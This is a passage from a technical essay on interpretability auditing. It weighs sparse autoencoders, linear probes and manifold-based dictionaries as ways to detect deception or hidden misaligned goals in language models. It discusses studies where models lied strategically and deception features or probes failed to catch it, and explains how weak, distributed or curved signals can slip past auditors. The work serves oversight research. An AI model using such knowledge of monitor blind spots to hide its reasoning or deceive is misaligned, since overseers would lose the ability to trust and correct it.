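The failed suppression is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppressing a feature that is already inactive during a lie changes nothing, so the lie should continue. Suppression is informative only for features that were active, and DeLeeuw and colleagues do not report which of the 100 were. They also suggest that lying may be inseparable from the ability to play the game. If so, the interventions that reduced the model to repeating "I am" may have altered the features responsible for lying but disrupted the model's other abilities too.

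### Separating trades from refusals

DeLeeuw and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they ignored the labels. They wrote 149 prompts based on the insider-trading scenario and sorted Llama 70B's answers into executed trades, trades found but not executed, and refusals. They then applied t-SNE, which maps data in two dimensions so that similar points lie close together, to the activations of about 65,000 SAE features. Executed trades and refusals formed separate clusters in both the 70B model and an 8B one.

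This test compared answers that place an order with answers that decline to. The two kinds of answer contain different words, so an auditor could have sorted them equally well by reading them. That makes the test easier than separating deceptive from compliant answers, which is how the paper presents it. The features that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns", none of which concerns deceit.

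The evidence also consists of maps and heatmaps, with no accuracy measured on held-out answers. A t-SNE map can make groups look more distinct than they are. The labelled features failed on the game and the pooled ones succeeded on insider trading, so the difference could come from the task instead of the pooling. A proper comparison would require pooling the features on lies and honest answers from the game.

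### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

The deception features may have failed to register the lying for at least three reasons. The labels may be wrong, and a feature with an unrelated label may track the lie. The dictionary may have no feature for this kind of lying. Or the signal may be spread over many features, each of which changes too little to notice. DeLeeuw and colleagues mention both bad labels and distributed computation, but their data cannot distinguish between the two.

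An auditor could test why the labelled features did not register the lying by comparing many honest and dishonest answers from one model, matched so that they differ in little else. If only the labels are wrong, some single feature will separate the two groups. If the signal is spread across features, no single feature will separate them, but a classifier that combines many of them will. If the SAE has lost the signal, only a classifier on the original activations will work.

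### Labels that cover more than the feature does

A label based on the text that activates a feature can show what the feature responds to but not what it misses. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures a feature's sensitivity, the probability that it fires on texts similar to the ones that activate it. If a feature for harmful requests has a sensitivity of 0.3, it fails to fire on 70% of requests similar to those that activate it.

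For each feature, they collected 15 activating passages and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new ones with the same properties. The sensitivity score is the fraction of new passages that activate the feature. They deliberately left the feature's written label out of the prompt. In early trials, including an automatic label had made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were sometimes too general.

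In a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Poorly generated passages did not cause the low sensitivity. Human judges who did not know where each passage came from rated 79% of the generated passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for real examples.

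Most features scored well on sensitivity, though, so low sensitivity in this narrow sense is unlikely to explain why four deception features all failed to fire. Overly general labels are a more likely explanation. If the "deception and betrayal" feature actually fires on stories about betrayal, it can detect every such story and still miss a politician's calm assurance that he is a Liberal. Tian and colleagues also had to exclude rare features and features that need a long context, and these may well include the ones that matter for strategic lying.

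Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those of a million. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature for mathematics, for example, stops firing on algebra once the dictionary has a separate algebra feature. An auditor who trains a larger dictionary to fill the gaps in a smaller one may therefore get individual features that are less reliable.

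### How many features a concept occupies

If a concept is spread out, it helps to have a number for how widely. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, use two. Let $A_{c,k}$ be the average activation of feature $k$ on inputs that contain concept $c$, and let $B_{c,k}$ be its share of the total, so that the shares for each concept add up to 1. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares,

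$$\text{EffFeat}(c) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k B_{c,k}\log B_{c,k}\Big),$$

and the top-one concentration is the largest share, $\max_k B_{c,k}$.

If 400 features have equal shares, the effective number is 400 and the top-one concentration is 0.0025. If one feature has half the total and 400 others split the rest equally, the effective number is 40 and the top-one concentration is 0.5. The second concept would look badly scattered from its effective number alone, although an auditor could easily find its main feature.

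Yang and colleagues studied six relations, such as a person's birth city or employer, in a GPT-2 model they had trained on invented biographies. In an ordinary SAE, each relation had an effective number of features in the hundreds to thousands and a top-one concentration close to zero at every layer. When they continued training the SAE with labels for the relations, reserving one feature for each, the effective number fell to about 1.

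The figures for the ordinary SAE probably exaggerate how scattered the relations were. The measure averages activations without subtracting what the relations share, so a feature that fires on every question about a person counts towards all six. A concept that lies on a curve can also break into many local fragments, which would raise the figures. Yang and colleagues also report the mutual information gap, which is less open to this objection. It compares how much information the best and second-best features carry about a relation, such as birth city. The gap was zero for all six relations in the ordinary SAE, so no single feature stood out for any of them.

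The experiment used a small model, artificial text and a few relations. The repair also requires the auditor to name the concepts in advance and label examples of them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one features come from this supervision and may not reflect how the model stores the relations.

### The arithmetic of weak signals

A signal can be easy to detect across many features combined even when it is barely detectable in any one of them. As a simple example, suppose that each of 400 features has an average activation 0.1 standard deviations higher when the model lies, and that the features otherwise vary independently with a normal distribution.

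A standard measure of a detector is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. If the average scores of the two groups are $d$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(d/\sqrt{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For one feature $d = 0.1$ and the AUC is 0.53, which is barely better than guessing.

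Adding up all 400 features multiplies the difference between the averages by 400, to 40, but multiplies the standard deviation by only $\sqrt{400} = 20$. The groups are then $40/20 = 2$ standard deviations apart, and the AUC is 0.92. A monitor based on the sum would be useful, even though an auditor checking the features one at a time would dismiss all of them.

This gain depends heavily on the noise being independent. If every pair of features has a correlation of $\rho$ in its noise, the separation of a sum of $n$ features becomes

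$$d_n = \frac{d\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}} .$$

With $\rho = 0.01$, the 400 features together separate the two classes by only 0.90 standard deviations, and the AUC drops to 0.74. Adding more features of the same kind hardly helps, because $d_n$ cannot exceed $d/\sqrt{\rho} = 1$, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.76. Features in a real dictionary surely share some noise, for example through the topic of the text. If some other features carry this noise without the signal, a trained classifier can recover part of the lost separation by giving them negative weights.

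Finding the individual features is a separate problem. To detect a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two equal groups, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

examples in each group, where $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is the threshold for a test with false-alarm rate $\alpha$. For one feature chosen in advance, $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 1.96 and $n$ is about 1,570. An auditor who searches a dictionary of 65,536 features must be far stricter, because at a rate of 5% more than 3,000 irrelevant features would pass by chance. Dividing 0.05 by 65,536 raises the threshold to about 4.95 and the number of examples to roughly 6,700 lies and 6,700 honest answers.

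That is how many examples it takes to find one particular feature with reasonable certainty. Since there are 400 such features, a few would turn up with fewer examples. With 1,570 examples per group, about six should pass the strict test. With 75 per group, about what 149 prompts could provide, the expected number is 0.003. The auditor would also have to recognise the six as signs of lying, even though each has a harmless label and an AUC of 0.53.

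Pooling needs data as well, because nobody knows beforehand which 400 features to add. Consider a simple probe that weights every feature by the difference between its averages in the two groups. With $p$ features, $n$ examples per group and independent noise, its separation on new answers is roughly

$$\frac{D^2}{\sqrt{D^2 + 2p/n}},$$

where $D = 2$ is the separation that perfect weights would give. With 1,000 examples per group and 65,536 features the AUC is only about 0.60, since small errors in tens of thousands of irrelevant weights drown the signal. If the same signal is available among 4,000 numbers, the typical size of a residual stream, the AUC is about 0.79. So a probe may do better on the raw activation than on SAE features even if the SAE has lost nothing. Better training methods would improve both figures, especially if they exploit the fact that most of the weights should be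 zero.

With at most 30 games per model, *The Secret Agenda* could not have detected a pattern of lying spread over 400 features by examining features one at a time. This does not show that the lying was spread that way.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An auditor who works with SAE features does not see the reconstruction error, $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. SAE training favours frequent and strong signals, so this error can include weak signals that later layers depend on.

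Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team measured this loss in 2025 for harmful user intent, a concept close to an auditor's interests. They trained linear probes on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using about 4,000 prompts made up of harmful requests and harmless instructions. They disguised some of the harmful prompts with jailbreaks, tricks for getting past a model's refusals, and made some dangerous-looking prompts innocuous, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training data.

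A probe on the full activations reached an AUC above 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. The AUC of a probe on the SAE's reconstructions was less than 0.002 lower on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The reconstructions kept enough information to separate the prompts in the training data but discarded some that the probe needed to generalise. Training the SAE further on chat conversations reduced the gap on unfamiliar prompts only to 0.039.

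A loss of 0.048 from a near-perfect score is noticeable but modest, so most of the information survived, at least for harmful intent. This does not establish that it survived in a form an auditor could find.

### SAE features against linear probes

Smith and colleagues also tried classifiers that used only a few SAE features. They expected these to generalise better than a full probe, because a classifier limited to a few clean concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. The best single feature did not fit the training prompts well. A classifier with about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse than the full probe on unfamiliar ones. Further training on chat data closed about half of that gap. Because of this result and similar ones elsewhere, the team moved most of its effort away from basic SAE research.

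The features did help reveal an accidental difference between the two groups. One of the features that best separated them responded to question marks, because only the harmless data contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before training the probes, so the SAE contributed to the full probe's success.

Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind Anthropic's auditing game, objected that the experiment does not test whether SAEs decompose activations correctly. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might give no advantage, because a classifier restricted to a few good concepts need not generalise better than one that uses everything. The DeepMind side replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but a large gap means that the SAE did not find the right concept, or that harmful intent is not a single concept for the model. Both points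 seem right, since the experiment is strong evidence about what someone can detect with a few of the dictionary's entries but weak evidence about what the dictionary contains. Marks grants that anyone who hoped for an exhaustive catalogue of a model's concepts has reason to be disappointed.

Other comparisons mostly agree. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) covers 113 classification datasets. SAE features performed best on some, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. The same researchers write in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising early results kept disappearing once they looked harder for a strong alternative method. However, Anthropic researchers found a slight advantage for SAE features in detecting misuse of biology when they used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt.

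In tests on real models, the data labels may be wrong. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from known features. Linear probes identified when a feature was present with an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The probes covered only the 4,096 most frequent features, which an SAE should find easiest.

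Newer SAE designs have so far brought only limited gains. In *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026), a new kind of SAE beats earlier ones on a standard benchmark but improves only marginally on the 113 datasets.

For deception, the gap may be small when the classifier can use the whole dictionary. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained lie detectors for Gemma 2 27B on full activations and on Gemma Scope features. The two kinds performed about equally well, with the SAE features mostly slightly behind. This makes it less likely that the deception features in *The Secret Agenda* failed to register because the dictionary lacked the signal entirely, though the models and the lies were different. Overly broad labels and a signal scattered across features are both consistent with that failure, and they could easily occur together.

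### A probe needs examples of the right kind of lie

A linear probe combines weak signals automatically, because training gives every component of the activation a weight. This training requires labelled examples, and Moustafa and colleagues' results show how closely those examples must match the behaviour the probe is meant to detect.

Probes trained on several kinds of deception were tested on four other kinds in Mistral Small 24B. At two-thirds of the model's depth, an ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.84 on lies about whether the speaker was a human or an AI, but only 0.56 when the model concealed that it knew a user's gender. When the model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous, the AUC was 0.13, which means the probe usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

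The model's activations did contain information about the lies. Moustafa and colleagues also asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive, trained a separate probe on the activations after that question for half of each test set, and tested it on the other half. This probe scored 0.95 on the same false denials and between 0.82 and 1.00 on all four kinds of lie. The comparison is not exact, because the follow-up question may itself have made the lies easier to detect. Still, the first probe had evidently not learned a general direction for lying.

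Something similar can happen even when every concept is a clean direction. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) considers a model that stores more concepts than it has dimensions. If the training data pair concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, a linear probe can work on both pairs but fail when concepts 1 and 3 first appear together, because its weights do not correct for the new interference between their directions. SAEs also fail on such combinations. More flexible classifiers could handle some of these cases, but they might compute an answer that the model never uses.

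An auditor looking for an unknown goal has a harder task than these researchers, who all knew which answers were lies. An auditor who has already caught the model behaving suspiciously can train a probe on those examples and use it to search for more. Without such examples, the auditor must train the probe on some other kind of deception and hope that it generalizes.

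## Concepts stored on curves instead of directions

A linear probe can add up hundreds of weak signals, but it can detect a property only if that property raises some weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. Some properties don't raise any such sum, even though the activation determines them completely, as an example with just four points on a circle can show.

### Four seasons on a circle

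Suppose a model stores the season in two dimensions of its activations, as a point on the unit circle. Spring is at $(1,0)$, summer at $(0,1)$, autumn at $(-1,0)$ and winter at $(0,-1)$. An auditor wants to know whether the clocks change in the stored season, as they do in spring and autumn.

Spring and autumn average to $(0,0)$, as do summer and winter, so a probe that compares the two class averages finds no difference. Other linear probes fail too, because a linear score $w\cdot(x,y)+b$ averages $b$ over each pair of seasons. It therefore can't be positive for both spring and autumn and negative for both summer and winter. A threshold can at best separate one season from the other three, and the AUC is 0.5 for every $w$.

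A nonlinear score separates the classes perfectly. If $\theta$ is the angle, then

$$\cos 2\theta = x^2 - y^2$$

is 1 in spring and autumn and −1 in summer and winter. The model could compute the property in its next layer with only two neurons, one for $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and one for $\text{ReLU}(-x)$, because their sum is 1 in spring and autumn and 0 otherwise. If that layer wrote the sum to the residual stream along a new direction, a linear probe on a later layer could find it. An auditor who collected activations only from the earlier layer would miss it.

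No single SAE feature can mark the clock change at the earlier layer either. A feature's activation is $\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{x}+t)$, so within this plane the feature fires on one side of a straight line, and no line has spring and autumn on one side and summer and winter on the other. An SAE may instead give each season its own feature, since it then needs only one active feature at a time. If the model misbehaved only when the clocks changed, an auditor would see four accurate season labels and no sign of the misbehavior.

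Adding the activations of the dictionary's spring and autumn features still separates the classes. A classifier on SAE features would succeed here where a linear probe on the activation fails, which is the reverse of the result for harmful intent. But the auditor has to know which features to add, and even four seasons allow 16 groupings. A flexible decoder can recover all of them, including those the model never uses.

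### Circles in trained language models

Language models arrange some concepts in circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for structures that do not break down into separate directions. They call a structure irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because one coordinate limits what the other can be. Latitude and longitude could vary independently, so a plane that stores them might be reducible.

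Engels and colleagues searched for these structures with ordinary SAEs. An SAE tends to represent a circle with many features that have similar directions, so they grouped features by the angle between their directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century. When they scored 1,000 groups for irreducibility, the days group ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

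To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the activation's position on the circle to that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

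GPT-2 answered only 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions correctly, although its activations contain both circles. Finding a circle therefore does not show that the model can calculate with it. Engels and colleagues also found few other interpretable structures, and could not tell whether such structures are rare or their method misses them.

### How an SAE covers a curve

The seasons example suggests that an SAE breaks a curve into pieces, but it could in principle do better. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, worked out when an SAE keeps a curved concept together and when it does not. They start from a generalised form of the linear representation hypothesis, the additive mixture of manifolds:

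$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i\in S}\mathbf{m}_i, \qquad \mathbf{m}_i\in\mathcal{M}_i .$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present in the input, and each concept $i$ contributes one point $\mathbf{m}_i$ from its own manifold $\mathcal{M}_i$. If every manifold is a straight ray from zero, the model reduces to the familiar sum of directions. Bhalla and colleagues use the model to make exact statements and do not claim that it holds for real networks.

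A manifold has two relevant dimensions. A single angle fixes a point on a circle, but the circle needs a flat plane to contain it, so its own dimension is one and its containing space has dimension $k=2$. An SAE captures a manifold if a fixed group $S^*$ of at most $k$ features reconstructs every point on it to within a small error $\varepsilon$:

$$\Big\|\mathbf{x}-\sum_{i\in S^*} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\|\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for all } \mathbf{x}\in\mathcal{M}.$$

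The group is then a set of coordinates for the concept, and the activations change smoothly as the concept changes. An auditor who looked at the whole group would see the curve.

An SAE can also reconstruct a manifold without capturing it. In shattering, each feature covers its own patch and the patches barely overlap, as with the four seasons. A longer curve needs more features, even if it lies in only a few dimensions. In dilution, several redundant features fire at each point, and the set of active features changes gradually along the curve. The total number of features is then far larger than $k$, often by a factor of ten. Both reconstruct the manifold well, so a low reconstruction error doesn't rule out either one.

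Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows under certain conditions. The manifold must lie in a flat space of $k$ dimensions, and the dictionary must contain $k$ directions that span exactly this space. The SAE must reconstruct the manifold with an error of at most some $\lambda$ (here an error bound, not the sparsity penalty). Finally, the cosine between any two directions in the dictionary must be smaller in absolute value than

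$$\frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

The features in $S^*$ then reconstruct the manifold with error at most a constant multiple of $\lambda$. The limit on the cosine is 1/3 for a circle and 1/7 for a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which needs four dimensions in the paper's construction.

Trained SAEs are unlikely to meet these conditions. Engels and colleagues' search worked because SAEs learn many similar directions for one circle, which the limit on the cosine rules out. The theorem also assumes an idealised encoder that picks directions one by one and may give them negative weights. A ReLU encoder's activations are never negative, so two directions can cover no more than a wedge of the plane, and covering a full circle centred on zero takes at least three. At least two of those must have a cosine of 1/2 or more in absolute value, which breaks the limit. The theorem shows when a dictionary's geometry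 allows capture, but it gives little reason to expect capture in practice.

### From artificial manifolds to Llama

Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data built from known shapes. They made six versions of each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips and helices. They placed these 48 manifolds at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space and scaled them to the same average size so that SAE training would not favor the larger ones. Each of the two million training examples was the sum of points from four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise.

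They then trained SAEs with 512 features, varying the limit on active features per input from 3 to 25. For each manifold, they measured how much of its contribution the SAE could reconstruct with about $k$ features. Reconstruction was best when the limit was around four. A tighter limit shattered the manifolds across unrelated groups of features, and a looser one diluted them. Nobody knows how many curved concepts a language model combines in one activation, so an auditor can't choose the right limit in advance.

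The experiment on a real model used activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for nine concepts, collected with prompts such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside" with varying numbers. Temperature, age and formality lay roughly along lines, days on a circle, years on a helix and colours on a bowl-shaped surface. Moving activations step by step from one value towards the next smoothly changed the model's words for temperature and colour.

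Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on this layer, with dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 features, and analysed the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. None of the designs solved the problem. On average, reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as they added features, well past the number of dimensions needed to contain it. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

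Most SAEs had some features that fired on years with a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade. An auditor who labeled one of these features "years ending in 7" would be correct but would not learn that the model represents the years as a single ordered timeline. Steering with one such feature may also fail, because it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it.

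Different SAE designs also split the same manifold in different ways. Their individual directions matched only weakly, but the activations of their features on a given manifold, taken together, agreed closely. This qualifies the finding of Peng and colleagues that most features reappear in larger dictionaries. Features may well be stable for concepts that are single directions, but for a curved concept, the curve could be what is stable rather than the individual features.

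### Grouping features by when they fire

An auditor might still find a concept scattered over many features by working out which features belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped features that point in similar directions, but features that cover distant parts of a curve may point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore looked at which features fire together and which tend not to.

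They used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ if feature $i$ is active and $-1$ if it is not. The model assigns each pattern of activity the probability

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly features $i$ and $j$ depend on each other after controlling for all the other features. Two features that often fire together only because both depend on a third would have a coupling near zero.

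Features that capture a manifold fire together, so their couplings are positive, while features that shatter it exclude one another, as features for spring and summer would, so their couplings are negative. Both kinds of coupling are strong, so a standard algorithm can group the features by coupling size, ignoring sign. On the artificial data, this grouping recovered all the types of manifold without labels.

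To compare methods on Llama, Bhalla and colleagues took the three features that best matched each of three known manifolds (colours, days and temperature). Ising couplings and a simpler measure, how often one feature fires given that another does, separated the three groups most clearly. The similarity of the features' directions did not separate them. They then ran the procedure without labels on an SAE with 32,768 features. It recovered temperature, colours and political bias as distinct groups, along with a manifold they had not known about, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

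Political bias is the closest of these to something an auditor would look for. But the texts came from a synthetic dataset for detecting bias, expanded with GPT-5, so the manifold reflects the slant of the text the model reads. The steering tests covered temperature, age, years, colours and days, but not political bias, so they don't show whether a position on this manifold affects which side the model favours.

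Bhalla and colleagues call the grouping unreliable and describe it as a workaround until better dictionaries exist. Many features respond to parts of several concepts, so the statistics of their joint activity mix those concepts up. The method also works least well when an SAE dilutes a manifold, which is what they found current SAEs do. In that case, some features fire together and others exclude each other. This mixture of positive and negative couplings does not form well-defined groups, so the procedure needs a further check that the activations in each group vary in only a few dimensions. An auditor who found no group for a suspicious concept could not conclude that the model lacks that concept.

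### Seven spokes instead of a ring

A curve drawn through known points may also pass through points that represent nothing in the model. If weekdays form a continuous ring, a point halfway between Wednesday and Thursday should stand for something, such as Wednesday night. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, Not a Ring* and found that weekdays behave more like seven separate states that happen to form a circle.

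They averaged the activations for each day of the week and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B, but they also ran sensitivity tests on Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. These tests rely on an earlier observation that later layers are affected little by small changes to the kind of activations a model normally produces, and more by changes to unusual activations.

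Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the curve at layer 2 and measured the effect at layer 28. Little changed near each weekday, but between weekdays the model switched quickly from one state to the next. In Llama, layer 28 was 3.7 times as sensitive to small movements along the curve between weekdays as at the weekdays themselves. This ratio was 6.7 in Mistral but only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. For changes in all directions combined, it was only 1.12 in Llama, 1.30 in Mistral and close to 1 in GPT-2 XL.

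Part of the effect could arise because the day names are separate words. When Gupta and colleagues excluded these words from the model's output, the pattern weakened but did not disappear. They also caution that researchers do not yet know what causes regions of low sensitivity, or whether these regions reliably mark normal activations.

Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response than steering at layer 2. Other researchers had steered late in the network and taken the smooth change in behaviour as a sign of a continuous ring. But close to the output, a change in the activation translates almost directly into a change in word probabilities, and few layers remain to pull the activation towards one state or another. Bhalla and colleagues had steered at layer 19, between the two.

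The best earlier evidence that the weekday circle is continuous came from Engels and colleagues, who found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifts it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues saw the same shifts when they combined 22 clock times with the seven days. But the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle.

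They then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size along the direction separating late from early shifted the predicted hour by one to two hours. Llama therefore represents the time of day, but not as a position between weekdays.

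Prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", did not fill the gaps either. Their activations stayed close to the line from the centre of the circle to one of the two days. These lines are the "spokes" in the paper's title. As the prompt became more balanced, the activations moved inwards along that line, and at an even split they were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the prompt was certain.

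The last test used 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday. The raw activations for any one day were widely scattered. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the final word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the radius of the circle, leaving seven clusters, which means that context had mostly shifted the whole circle without rotating it.

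If the model has only seven weekday states, then seven SAE features, one for each day, describe them correctly and don't split up a hidden continuous timeline. Steering along a fitted curve can also mislead an auditor. Unless ordinary text produces the intermediate points, the test shows how the model responds to activations that don't occur in normal use.

The seasons example doesn't depend on whether the circle is continuous. It uses only the four seasons, and a property that holds on opposite sides of a circle has no single direction either way. In the uncertainty result, distance from the centre reflects how much certainty the prompt expresses, so a "Monday" feature could mean something different when it fires weakly than when it fires strongly. An auditor who labels the feature from its strongest examples would miss this difference.

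Gupta and colleagues studied only one concept, which has just seven values, and they suggest colour as a fairer test. Continuous manifolds may still be the right description for colour, temperature or quantities such as the number of characters in a line of text, which one model computes across several layers.

### Codes that no linear map can read

A circle is curved but lies in a flat plane, so a linear probe with two outputs can recover both coordinates of the season, and an auditor who removes the plane from the activation also removes the season. Engels and colleagues call their circles linear in this sense. Once the auditor knows what to look for, linear tools can find and delete such a concept, even if they cannot read every property that depends on it.

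*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) cites small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained in 2024 to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as an order of magnitude, so two occurrences of the same symbol lay along the same line at different scales.

As a simplified example, let the symbols A and B have directions $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, and let the three places in a sequence have weights 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A becomes

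$$\mathbf{a}+0.1\,\mathbf{b}+0.01\,\mathbf{a}=1.01\,\mathbf{a}+0.1\,\mathbf{b}.$$

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the third symbol is A. If it is, the coefficient of $\mathbf{a}$ is 0.01, 0.11, 1.01 or 1.11, depending on the other two symbols. If it isn't, the coefficient is 0, 0.1, 1 or 1.1. The two sets of values alternate, so no threshold separates them. The coefficient of $\mathbf{b}$ doesn't help, because it is always 1.11 minus the coefficient of $\mathbf{a}$. To read the third symbol, a decoder must identify the largest component, subtract it and repeat.

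An SAE could learn one feature for A and one for B, and both labels would be right. The exact activation strengths would then encode the order of the symbols, but a difference of 0.01 in a value near 1 looks like noise.

Some representations that appear nonlinear turn out to be linear when the probe is trained on different labels. In 2022, researchers reported that a small GPT trained on the board game Othello represented the board nonlinearly. Nanda and colleagues then showed that a linear probe could read the board state if they labelled each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white.

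Geiger and colleagues stated in August 2025 that nobody had yet found a nonlinearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained large language model. A causal variable is a quantity inside the model that affects its output, which an experimenter can confirm by changing it. The closest candidate for a counterexample since then is *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026), in which nonlinear interventions affected refusal more than linear ones did. But an intervention can be effective without matching the model's own encoding, so the statement still seems to hold, though only tentatively.

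The lack of examples is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the searches used linear tools. Geiger and colleagues list studies of arithmetic, factual recall, truthfulness and other tasks that all assume a linear map will reveal the relevant variable if it exists. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation of an answer draws on the hint that influenced the answer. The paper states that its methods cannot detect a pathway that the model does not represent linearly at the place they examine.

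Nobody has shown that a model stores a misaligned goal on a curve or in a nonlinear code. The confirmed curves represent everyday concepts such as calendars, numbers and colours, and the magnitude code comes from small networks trained on an artificial task. The persona features behind emergent misalignment were directions that researchers could use to steer the model. This is some evidence that harmful dispositions take a linear form, but the features were found with an SAE, which looks for directions and could hardly have found anything else.

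A curve could still matter in an audit. For instance, a model might store how far to favour a user's approval over accuracy as a continuous quantity, and an SAE might split that quantity into features that each cover one range of values in certain contexts. Each feature would have a narrow label that probably looked harmless. This is an extrapolation from how SAEs treat years and temperatures, and no experiment has tested it.

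### Dictionaries designed for curves

Grouping features after training is awkward partly because nothing in SAE training encourages the features that represent a curve to stay together. The loss function penalizes each feature separately, so a concept that needs two coordinates incurs a larger penalty than one that needs a single direction. Researchers have begun instead to train dictionaries whose basic unit is not a single direction.

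*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces single directions with blocks of several directions. The encoder keeps only the few blocks with the largest total activation, and each block counts once no matter how many of its directions are active. A penalty shrinks the dimensions a block does not need, so a five-dimensional block could end up using only two dimensions to represent a circle. The paper proves that a single wide enough block can represent a multi-dimensional concept, and that the best solution under its assumptions recovers the right subspace.

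In the seasons example, one block could cover the whole plane, giving an auditor a single unit called "season" instead of four. The auditor would still have to examine positions within the block to discover that spring and autumn have something in common.

Bilinear autoencoders address that problem more directly. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, replace each linear feature with a quadratic one, which depends on products of pairs of numbers in the activation:

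$$z(\mathbf{x})=\mathbf{x}^{\top}Q\,\mathbf{x}.$$

For the seasons, a matrix $Q$ with 1 and −1 on its diagonal gives $x^2-y^2$, the score that separates the seasons in which the clocks change from the others. A single unit can therefore represent a property that no SAE feature can. Training may not find that unit, however, because the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations, and this objective doesn't favor the property an auditor cares about.

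Dooms and colleagues report that multidimensional structures are very common in language models and that combining quadratic units into larger ones consistently improves reconstruction. When they trained autoencoders with different built-in assumptions about geometry, the dictionary entries differed, but the autoencoders recovered the same subspace of the activations. Bhalla and colleagues saw much the same pattern across ordinary SAEs. An auditor can therefore put more trust in where these methods locate a concept than in how any one of them splits it into dictionary entries.

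## A character count assembled across layers and attention heads

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces in detail how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in the current line of text, represents the count as a curve, and uses it to decide where to break the line. Several attention heads contribute to the count, and no single head or feature holds all of it. The count is a useful test case for auditing methods because researchers know its correct value at every token.

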